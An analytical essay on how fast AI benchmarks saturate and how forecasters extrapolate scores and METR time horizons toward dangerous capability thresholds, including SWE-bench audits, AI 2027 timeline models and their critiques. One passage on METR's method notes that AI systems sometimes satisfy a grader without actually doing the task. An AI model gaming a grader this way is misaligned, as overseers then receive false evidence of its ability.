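Scores on several AI benchmarks have risen from near zero to nearly full marks in under two years, so forecasters can now check whether the last points take the longest to gain. Progress slowed at around 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a bug-fixing benchmark, but sped up on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, after the best score passed 40%.

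### How fast the scores rose

Scores rose fastest on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people could solve all of its environments when it launched in March 2026, while leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). That run used a test set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up, the same model scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. GPT-6.2 Astra was therefore either zero or about 30 points from a full score, depending on the set-up.

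OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the older ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025 (Chollet and colleagues, 2025), and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% eighteen months later. Phan and colleagues (2025), who built Humanity's Last Exam to test reasoning across many academic disciplines, reported a best score of 8% in early 2025. Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, although that model could use tools.

GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that are hard even for experts from neighbouring fields, took longer to saturate than most benchmarks. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, says experts wrote it at the end of 2023 and models saturated it only in the winter of 2025. Scores jumped when OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, but still had room to rise.

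Epoch AI gives scores for the other two benchmarks at the start and end of 2025. The best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to 24% with o3 in December 2024 and reached 40.7% a year later. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 raised the best score from 55% to 71.7%, and by the end of 2025 it was 80.9%.

These dates limit how long each stretch can have taken, but they are not precise enough to identify the month in which systems passed 10%, 50% or 90%.

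| Benchmark | From 10% to 50% | From 50% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | Under 8 months | Still below 90% in November 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Under 18 months | Under 18 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Under 22 months | Still below 90% in November 2026 |
| FrontierMath | Over 12 months | Under 9 months |
| SWE-bench Verified | Complete by December 2024 | Over 14 months |

Systems completed both stretches of ARC-AGI-2 within the same 18 months. The FrontierMath row is based on the assumption that a system that solves nearly all of the hardest problems would also score over 90% on the rest. The dates are too far apart to measure how long progress beyond 90% took on any of these benchmarks.

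FrontierMath is a good test of the straight-line formula. The best score rose by 16.7 points during 2025, or about 1.4 points a month. With 59.3 points left, the formula would have predicted a score of 100% in the summer of 2029. Including the jump from 2% in the trend moves the date to the second half of 2027, which is still about a year after a model scored 98% on the hardest tier. The formula's predictions were too late because models improved much faster in 2026 than in 2025.

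SWE-bench Verified looks like the opposite case, in which the last stretch drags on. But much of the slowdown came from the benchmark.

### Wrong answer keys and leaked answers

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had created. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the company checked whether the remaining failures were the models' fault.

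Its audit covered the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was a test that rejects correct solutions. One problem's tests fail any fix that does not include a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description. Other tests check for work outside the description, as in one case where the tests cover three bugs but the description covers only one.

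About 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%, are faulty. An engineer who solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%. The record of 80.9% was therefore close to the highest score a system could earn fairly. A forecaster who treated the remaining 19 points as missing ability would have overestimated how long systems would take to become fully competent at this kind of task.

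The audit also found an error in the other direction, benchmark contamination, which means that a model has seen the test problems or their answers in its training data. The bugs in SWE-bench Verified come from public projects, and developers train models on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Its written reasoning on one of them included a parameter that the tests required but the description left out, and the software version that had introduced that parameter.

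OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every problem, over as many as 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced exact details of some of the problems or their original fixes. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash did so from only the problem's identification number.

Those 31 unlikely successes amount to six points, which is how much the best score rose in the six months before the audit. Faulty tests had lowered scores and leaked answers had raised them, so by then neither the scores nor their rate of increase reliably measured coding ability.

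Epoch AI had doubted that faulty problems explained the plateau, because earlier reviews put the error rate at 5% to 10% and 87% of the problems were solved by at least one model in its own runs. OpenAI's audit weakens both points. It found a higher error rate, and a model that has memorized the original fix can pass an unfair test, so the 87% figure does not prove that the tests are fair.

### How many benchmarks are saturated?

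The broadest evidence on saturation comes from Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They examined 60 text-only benchmarks, most of them from AI developers' own reports or widely cited papers. For each one, they compared the best score with the fifth best and asked whether the gap was larger than chance would produce:

saturation index = e^(−(gap / standard error of the gap)²)

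The index is 1 if the top five models have the same score and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7.

The finding that nearly half of all benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. The benchmarks have from a few dozen to several hundred thousand tasks. To stop the largest ones from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if a benchmark with *n* tasks had only √*n*. Suppose the best model scores 90% on a benchmark of 400 tasks and the fifth best scores 86%. The formula treats the 400 tasks as 20 and gives an index of 0.86, which counts as high saturation. With all 400 tasks, the index would be 0.05, which counts as low. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full task counts across their data, the ranking of the benchmarks stayed much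 the same, but only 18% of them remained in the same category, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the count of saturated benchmarks.

The index also ignores how high the scores are. If the top five models all scored between 26% and 30% on the same 400 tasks, the index would be 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and distinguish it from true saturation, in which scores are also near their ceiling. They concede the two are often hard to tell apart. A forecaster who reads that a benchmark is saturated should therefore check the scores before concluding that AI systems have mastered the tasks.

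Several popular ways of protecting a benchmark from saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks with secret test questions were about as saturated as public ones, though only four of the 60 kept their questions secret. Benchmarks with open-ended questions were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated: 55% of those more than five years old were, compared with 43% of those less than two years old, though the difference could be due to chance. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the saturation formula uses the standard error, which is smaller when a benchmark has more tasks.

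Even benchmark builders misjudge how long their tests will last. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI designed MirrorCode to be very hard, but models had saturated many of the early tasks before its release. An AI system has to rebuild an existing program from its documentation, and it can run the original but not see its code. The hardest task models could definitely do was to rebuild a program of about 16,000 lines, which Adamczewski guesses would take an experienced engineer several weeks.

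### Forecasts of scores

In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a forecasting contest on AI benchmarks. The forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, to reach about 13% by June 2022, but it reached about 50%. Grey and Segerie (2025) hold in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that new capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. The MATH result is a clear example. More recent forecasts of benchmark scores have been much more accurate.

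At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to predict several benchmark scores for the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, 421 people took part, most of them early in AI careers or outside the field. Half expected that by 2030 AI could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so the group expected much faster AI progress than the public did.

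| Benchmark | Best score at the end of 2024 | Median forecast for 2025 | Best score in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

RE-Bench has no percentage scale. A score of 0 matches each task's starting code, and 1 matches a solution by human experts.

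The forecasts were close for FrontierMath and RE-Bench, too low for OSWorld and too high for SWE-bench Verified. Some forecasters predicted scores near 90% on SWE-bench Verified, arguing that benchmarks fill up quickly once scores start to climb. They did not allow for faulty problems, and could not have known how many there were before OpenAI's later audit.

The largest error was on Cybench, the benchmark closest to a dangerous capability, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Some forecasters ignored the existing trend because the tasks seemed hard. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores, which would attract scrutiny. This second group was in effect forecasting what companies would disclose, so its error is weak evidence of how well it understood the technology.

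Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, placed third in that survey. On January 14, 2026, she predicted that by the end of the year the best system would have a 50% time horizon of 24 hours on METR's software tasks, with a range of about 15 to 40 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she went higher in case progress was speeding up. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, more than double the previous model's. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and raised it to over 100 hours.

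The new measurement had a wide 95% interval, from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Cotra relied more on the results for individual tasks. Of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time. She also argued that large projects consist mostly of smaller pieces, so a system that could reliably do two weeks of work might make steady progress on projects of almost any size, although she doubted that this would work completely.

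### Forecasts of real-world effects

Cotra's forecast of a real-world effect hardly changed. In January she had put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026 at 10%. Other forecasters told her this seemed a bit high, but after the February result she thought it was about right again. Although her expected time horizon had risen more than fourfold, she still thought AI systems lacked the research judgment and creativity the work requires. A forecaster who is badly wrong about a score may have little reason to change a forecast about the danger if the ability the score measures was never the main obstacle.

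The AI Digest survey also asked forecasters about AI's effects on revenue and public opinion. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the true figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI points out that the survey gave an out-of-date starting figure, though it estimates that a correct one would have raised the forecast only to about $19 billion. Forecasters overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

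Other questions concerned the risk levels OpenAI assigned to its own models. Forecasters gave a 60% chance that the level for cybersecurity would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the level for acting autonomously would do the same, and both rose. Forecasters gave only a 30% chance that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high, but it did. Many had doubted that models could give non-experts much help with such weapons.

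Three events are too few to show a general bias, and outcomes given a 30% chance should happen fairly often. Still, the forecasters underestimated both hacking scores and weapons risk, the two subjects in the survey closest to catastrophic misuse.

People who agree about benchmark scores can still disagree about when AI will transform the world. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who expects such change to take decades. Much of their disagreement is over how well benchmark scores reflect the ability to do real work, a question that better forecasts of scores cannot settle.

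### Benchmarks and gaps

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes how AI might progress to superintelligence within a few years. One of the forecasting methods behind it deals directly with the difference between full marks and a real ability. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, call it "benchmarks and gaps". It first estimates when AI will saturate a benchmark and then adds time for everything that the benchmark leaves out:

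months to the goal = months to saturation + months to cross each gap

The forecasters' target milestone was a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies for each of its research engineers using 5% of its computing power. The forecasters used the benchmark RE-Bench and counted it as saturated at a score of 1.5, which they took to be roughly the level of the best human experts.

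RE-Bench consists of self-contained tasks with clear scores, but work at an AI company is rarely like that. Lifland and Jurkovic listed the differences and estimated how many months AI would need to overcome each one at the pace of progress in 2024. Two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch did the same.

| What the system must also handle | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
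| Projects that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The specialised work of AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| The required speed and low cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

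On these figures, a system with a perfect benchmark score would still be about three to six years from the goal at the 2024 pace. The sums are only a rough guide, because medians of skewed distributions do not add up exactly and the forecasters expected AI to speed up its own development.

With this method, Jurkovic's median date for a superhuman coder was 2027, Lifland's was 2028 and FutureSearch's was 2032. FutureSearch endorsed the method in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, but moved its own date to November 2033 after considering other factors.

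The method is clearly better than treating a 100% score as the endpoint, because forecasters must name what the test omits, and others can then dispute each item. Its weakness is that the months in the table are mostly judgments. Lifland's 80% range for the first gap alone ran from 2 months to 12 years.

### What critics found

The most detailed criticism came from a pseudonymous physicist, titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores, and the curve predicted saturation in 2026. titotal read the code and found that the simulation never used this curve, but instead used ranges for the saturation date that the forecasters had entered themselves.

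An S-curve levels off at a ceiling, but early data contain almost no information about where that ceiling is. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a ceiling of about 2.0. When titotal instead estimated the ceiling from the data, the curve levelled off near the scores that models had already reached, which would have meant that progress was nearly over. A ceiling of 1.4 would have implied that no system would ever reach 1.5.

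Lifland replied that a ceiling of around 0.5 made no sense when reference solutions already scored 1.0, and defended using judgment to adjust the fitted date. Later results support Lifland on the ceiling, since Gemini 3 Pro had scored 1.13 by the end of 2025. They also support titotal's broader point that forecasters could not estimate the ceiling from the data. When a forecaster extends an S-curve from the lower half of a benchmark, the forecast depends largely on the ceiling they choose.

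The gaps are harder to check because, as titotal objected, they are guesses about a technology that does not yet exist. *Comments on AI 2027* adds the historical argument that people are bad at listing what a task requires, so they find new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. If so, the method will tend to give too early a date for reaching the goal. The reply there is that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the goal than this one. The row for anything overlooked partly addresses the problem, but nobody knows how large its value should be.

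Lifland and Jurkovic later reported a coding error that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research along the way. The error shifted the model's median by about nine months. Lifland had already moved his own median for the method from 2028 to 2030 in a May 2025 update.

### The authors' later forecasts

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its methods with a single model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which used time horizons in place of RE-Bench. It put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old models had, largely because it projected less help from AI before that point. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that the new model has 33 parameters, and that changing just one of them, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move the date for automated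 coding from 2028 to 2049.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in the original scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. This forecast, too, was too high for a benchmark score and too low for an economic effect. The scenario had predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

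The dates then began to move closer. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the authors preferred to forecast from uplift, meaning how much faster engineers work with AI than without it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that the gain from AI, which is uplift minus one, doubles at a steady rate:

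months left = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated that engineers already worked twice as fast with AI, that the gain (the uplift minus one) doubled every five months, and that a 20-fold uplift would amount to automated coding. The gain therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. If the present uplift were only 1.04, the lowest figure Kokotajlo considered plausible, it would take nearly four years. The formula can be used without deciding what a full benchmark would mean, but it needs an accurate measurement of uplift, and estimates of that differ widely.

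The largest revision came on November 10, 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, a speed-up five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

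All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given even odds of this happening before 2029. The METR estimate was the biggest reason for the change, but it is imprecise. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

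Even so, that estimate bears more directly on a dangerous capability threshold than any benchmark score does. Anthropic's threshold for automated research describes a doubling of the pace of AI progress, so a forecaster who can measure the pace does not have to guess which benchmark score would correspond to that doubling.

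## Tests that grade tasks by human working time

Forecasters can rarely measure a dangerous capability as directly as they can measure the pace of AI research. For hacking or weapons, they depend on tests, and a test is more useful if its results can be compared with something outside the test. METR's time horizon expresses a system's ability as a length of human working time. If an expert thinks a certain attack would take a skilled person 40 hours, they can compare that estimate with a horizon of 12 hours, but not with a score of 70%.

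### From stopwatch to horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and times them on each task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one engineer needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it mostly relies on expert estimates.

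Each AI system then attempts every task six times, with tools and a limit on how long it may work. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. People review suspicious passes, because systems sometimes satisfy the grader without doing the task. METR then fits a curve to the results. It has the same S-shape as in item response theory, but human time takes the place of difficulty:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (task length / 50% horizon)^*β*)

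METR looks for the 50% horizon and the slope *β* that best match the system's passes and failures. The 80% horizon follows from the same curve:

80% horizon = 50% horizon / 4^(1/*β*)

Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 12 hours. If *β* is 1, its 80% horizon is three hours. If *β* is 0.6, the curve is flatter and the 80% horizon is only 71 minutes, which is roughly the pattern METR found for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. With a *β* of 0.6, the system completes 91% of 15-minute tasks, 66% of four-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks.

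A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours. AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The chance of success varies among tasks of the same length, rather than being 50% on each one. GPT-5, with an estimated horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

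METR's human times are for people who are new to the project, such as a freelancer on the first day. An employee who knows the code would be faster. The times are a fair measure of an AI's ability to hack, because an outside attacker is also new to the target's systems. They are a worse measure of its ability to replace an AI company's research staff, who know their own code well.

METR counts a task as long only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces, so a thousand separate one-hour problems count as one-hour tasks. A criminal campaign of a thousand separate one-hour break-ins therefore requires a horizon of about an hour, even though it would take one person half a year.

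The tasks cover software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a system with a 12-hour software horizon can do laboratory planning that takes a person 12 hours.

### Six points for each doubling

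Lewis found that about 6 points of raw score on METR's tasks correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. This fits the spread of METR's tasks, which take people from about a second to more than 20 hours. That range covers about 16 doublings, and 100 points divided by 16 is a little over 6 points per doubling.

The score therefore compresses large differences in horizon. A system that scores 90% has a horizon about 32 times as long as one that scores 60%, because the horizon doubles with every 6 points. Small errors in the score also become large errors in the horizon. If every task counts equally, 6 points are about 14 of METR's 228 tasks, so a handful of badly graded tasks can move a horizon by a fifth or more.

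A straight-line forecast of the score works better here than on most benchmarks. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the score rises by about 1.7 points a month for as long as the 6-point relation holds. The percent-of-benchmark forecast still fails because it arbitrarily treats a perfect score as the danger threshold. In the invented example below, a system scores 70% and has a horizon of two hours, and the formula gives 18 months whichever threshold is chosen.

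| Length of the dangerous task | Doublings still needed | Score at the threshold | True wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 2 | 82% | 7 months |
| 64 hours | 5 | 100% | 18 months |
| 1,000 hours | 9 | 124% | 32 months |

The forecast is 11 months too late for the eight-hour task and 14 months too early for the 1,000-hour one. No system can score 124%, so scores would sit at 100% for more than a year before the 1,000-hour threshold. The example also makes the benchmark look better than it is. None of METR's tasks in this suite takes longer than 30 hours, so real scores would level off before the horizon reached 64 hours.

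### The longest tasks ran out

METR anticipated this problem. In January 2026, its *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The change narrowed the uncertainty for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model at the time, lowering the upper end of its 95% interval from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest.

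The improvement lasted about a month. In February, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The interval is lopsided because passing most of the longest tasks shows that a system's horizon is at least that long but gives little evidence of how much longer it is. A system can also pass a task at least once without solving it reliably, and Cotra counts only four of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours as reliably solved.

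With so few informative tasks, choices that had once been minor began to matter. In a March 2026 note, METR tried several of them on Claude Opus 4.6:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 12-hour estimate |
|---|---|
| Leave out the publicly available tasks | Falls to about 7 hours |
| Pretend it passed every task under 15 minutes | Falls to about 9 hours |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | Falls by 10–15% |
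| Use other reasonable curves | Falls by up to 35% |

The drop to seven hours came almost entirely from a few machine-learning problems in RE-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one problem that Claude Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the successes were probably genuine. The model may just be very good at that kind of problem.

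Better performance on tasks under 15 minutes can shorten the 50% horizon because METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. When a system occasionally fails one, the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length and 80% at a shorter one. Without those failures, the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon falls to nine hours and the 80% horizon nearly doubles, to more than two hours.

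METR concludes that most reasonable alternatives would lower the recent 50% horizons, and many would raise the 80% horizons. The usual headline figure may therefore make systems look somewhat closer than they are to tasks that need only an occasional success, and somewhat further than they are from tasks that need fairly dependable work.

On May 8, METR published a time-horizon estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The page then listed three newer models, including GPT-5.5, without horizon estimates.

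The wide intervals around horizon estimates matter less for forecasting dates than they suggest, because an error of a factor of two in the horizon shifts the date by only one doubling time. With a threshold of 1,000 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the wait from February would be 27 months if Claude Opus 4.6 had a true horizon of 5.3 hours and 14 months if it had a horizon of 66 hours, so a twelvefold uncertainty in the horizon changes the date by about a year.

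Errors in the doubling time distort a forecast more, because they add up over every future doubling. METR's January revision shows how much the estimated doubling time depends on the tasks and years a forecaster uses.

| Models in the trend | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Wait from 12 to 1,000 hours, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 41 months |
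| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 27 months |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 19 months |

The first row hardly changed, partly because METR reused its earlier estimates for the oldest models instead of retesting them. In the other rows, the new tasks made progress look about a fifth faster. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models had not changed. METR suspects that the added tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It considers the new suite better, but nobody can tell from the data whether the old or new suite has the mix of tasks that matters for a dangerous capability.

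The choice of years matters even more, with the last column ranging from about a year and a half to almost three and a half years. Anyone who quotes a single date from a time-horizon trend has chosen which years to use and should state that choice.

### METR's longer ruler

METR released a new version of its task suite in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, and found that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. Exponential growth had therefore continued beyond the limit of the old tasks. A forecaster who interpreted the flattening of raw scores in the spring as a slowdown would have been wrong.

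The update also covers work in which success is a matter of judgment. Developers can't easily train models for such work because no computer can check, for example, whether a research direction is promising. An AI that could replace a company's researchers would have to be good at choosing promising directions.

METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet the same article reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. The two accounts of test design are hard to reconcile,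 since a design above the bar should be of some use. Both place the best models near METR's minimum standard, well below what their time horizons on checkable tasks would suggest.

The time horizon therefore probably makes the automation of AI research look closer than it is, though it is hard to say by how much. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish, so forecasters have no doubling time to extend. But moving from clearly inadequate to borderline within a year is fast progress, and it offers little support for the view that poor judgment will hold AI back for a decade.

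In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style time horizons and compared them with the length of research tasks that models handle inside AI companies. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, work inside OpenAI would lag the converted figure by about 18 months. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If so, the lag would keep growing, and no fixed correction would be large enough. The conversion may explain part of the gap, though. METR did not measure the long horizons in the comparison, and a rule fitted to weaker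 models may overstate how well the strongest ones would do on METR's tasks.

### How good are the human times?

A time horizon can be no more accurate than the human times used to calculate it, and these are rough. In its March note, METR estimates that 80% of individual attempt times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its researchers' estimates within a factor of four.

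Such noise inflates the measured horizons of the best systems. The tasks with the longest recorded times include some whose times are too high by accident, so a system that solves them gets credit for longer work than it has done. METR's attempt to remove this effect lowers the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, with a plausible range from no change to a 60% cut. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 30% cut would make the forecast date for reaching a threshold about two months later.

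*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, and the intervals around the horizons widened by 14%. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3.

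Such an error doesn't change the trend, because the trend depends on ratios between horizons. If every task takes people twice as long as METR recorded, every system's horizon is also twice as long, and the time the horizon takes to double stays the same.

ErnestScribbler also found an error that makes METR's horizons too short. METR averages only the successful human attempts. People who gave up or got the task wrong would often have needed longer, so leaving them out makes tasks look too short. Counting them raises horizons by 28% to 47%, which moves the forecast date for a threshold one to two months earlier and offsets much of METR's correction for noise. Neither adjustment comes close to changing a forecast by years.

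The trend itself could be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest engineers. The recorded times for long tasks would then be shorter than an average professional would need. Recent systems would have longer horizons than METR reports, and progress would be faster than the trend shows. ErnestScribbler had no data to test this and asked METR for it.

Even perfectly accurate human times would have to be converted into difficulty for AI. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested their curved conversion, in which difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes, on groups of related tasks left out of the fitting. It predicted successes and failures better than METR's straight-line method on all 12 of their measures. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of the corrected horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals.

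The correction matters little for present forecasts, since the best systems passed that region long ago. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's original chart almost exactly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how fast systems have improved at software, but less accurate about the length of task they can do. Forecasting when systems will manage a 1,000-hour operation depends on task length, and no data support the conversion from ability to hours at that length.

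### The same question in ordinary jobs

All the horizons so far come from METR's own tasks, so a flaw in how METR picks tasks could affect them all. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies technical progress, provide an outside check in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026). They asked people with experience of a job to grade how well AI did parts of it.

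The tasks came from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. GPT-4 screened the catalogue for tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time. The researchers tested 6,648 of these, with one or two concrete examples of each. Five of 41 language models answered each example in writing. Workers with relevant experience judged whether the example was realistic, reported how long it would take a person, and rated the answers from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see them. A rating of 7 means the answer is just good enough to use without editing, 8 that it matches an average worker's, and 9 that it is better.

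Across more than 60,000 ratings, 60% of the answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. Because of the screening, these percentages cover only work that AI might plausibly help with.

Longer tasks were only slightly harder. When systems succeeded on 60% of tasks of a given length, they succeeded on about 53% of tasks ten times as long. On a METR-style curve with a slope of 0.6, the success rate would fall to 27%. In about half of the job families, length made no statistically clear difference. The title's crashing wave refers to a steep curve, where systems go quickly from failing nearly all tasks of some length to passing nearly all of them. Mertens and colleagues instead found a rising tide, where success rates improved rapidly on both short and long tasks but without sudden jumps.

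Some of the flatness may come from the method. Workers guessed how long each task takes, and errors in those guesses blur any real connection between length and success. Each answer was also a single piece of text, whereas METR's tasks often require many steps that depend on one another. But a difference this large is unlikely to be only noise, so the slope METR measures on software can't be assumed to apply to other work.

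On such a flat curve, the 50% horizon is close to meaningless. The fitted curves cross 50% at roughly 100 hours if an answer has to be just good enough, and at a little over two and a half hours if it has to match an average worker. That one-point rise in the standard, on a nine-point scale, cuts the horizon by a factor of almost 40, so a claim that AI "can do 100-hour tasks" would reflect the choice of standard more than AI's ability.

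### Fast doublings and slow reliability

The study also has two results that seem to contradict each other. The length of task that models could handle at a fixed success rate doubled every 2.7 months, but the failure rate on tasks of a fixed length took 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve.

Both follow from the slope. METR's equation can be rewritten in terms of failures:

failures per success = (task length / 50% horizon)^*β*

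Each time the horizon doubles, the number of failures per success on a given task shrinks by a factor of 2^*β*. If *β* is 1, it halves. If *β* is 0.6, it falls by about a third. The slope that Mertens and colleagues measured is equivalent to a *β* of only 0.12, so a doubling of the horizon removes just 8% of the failures per success. It takes about eight and a half doublings to halve them:

time to halve failures per success = doubling time / *β*

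With a doubling time of 2.7 months, this comes to 23 months. The failure rate itself is a share of all attempts, so it takes somewhat longer to halve while failures are common. That gives the two to three years in the study.

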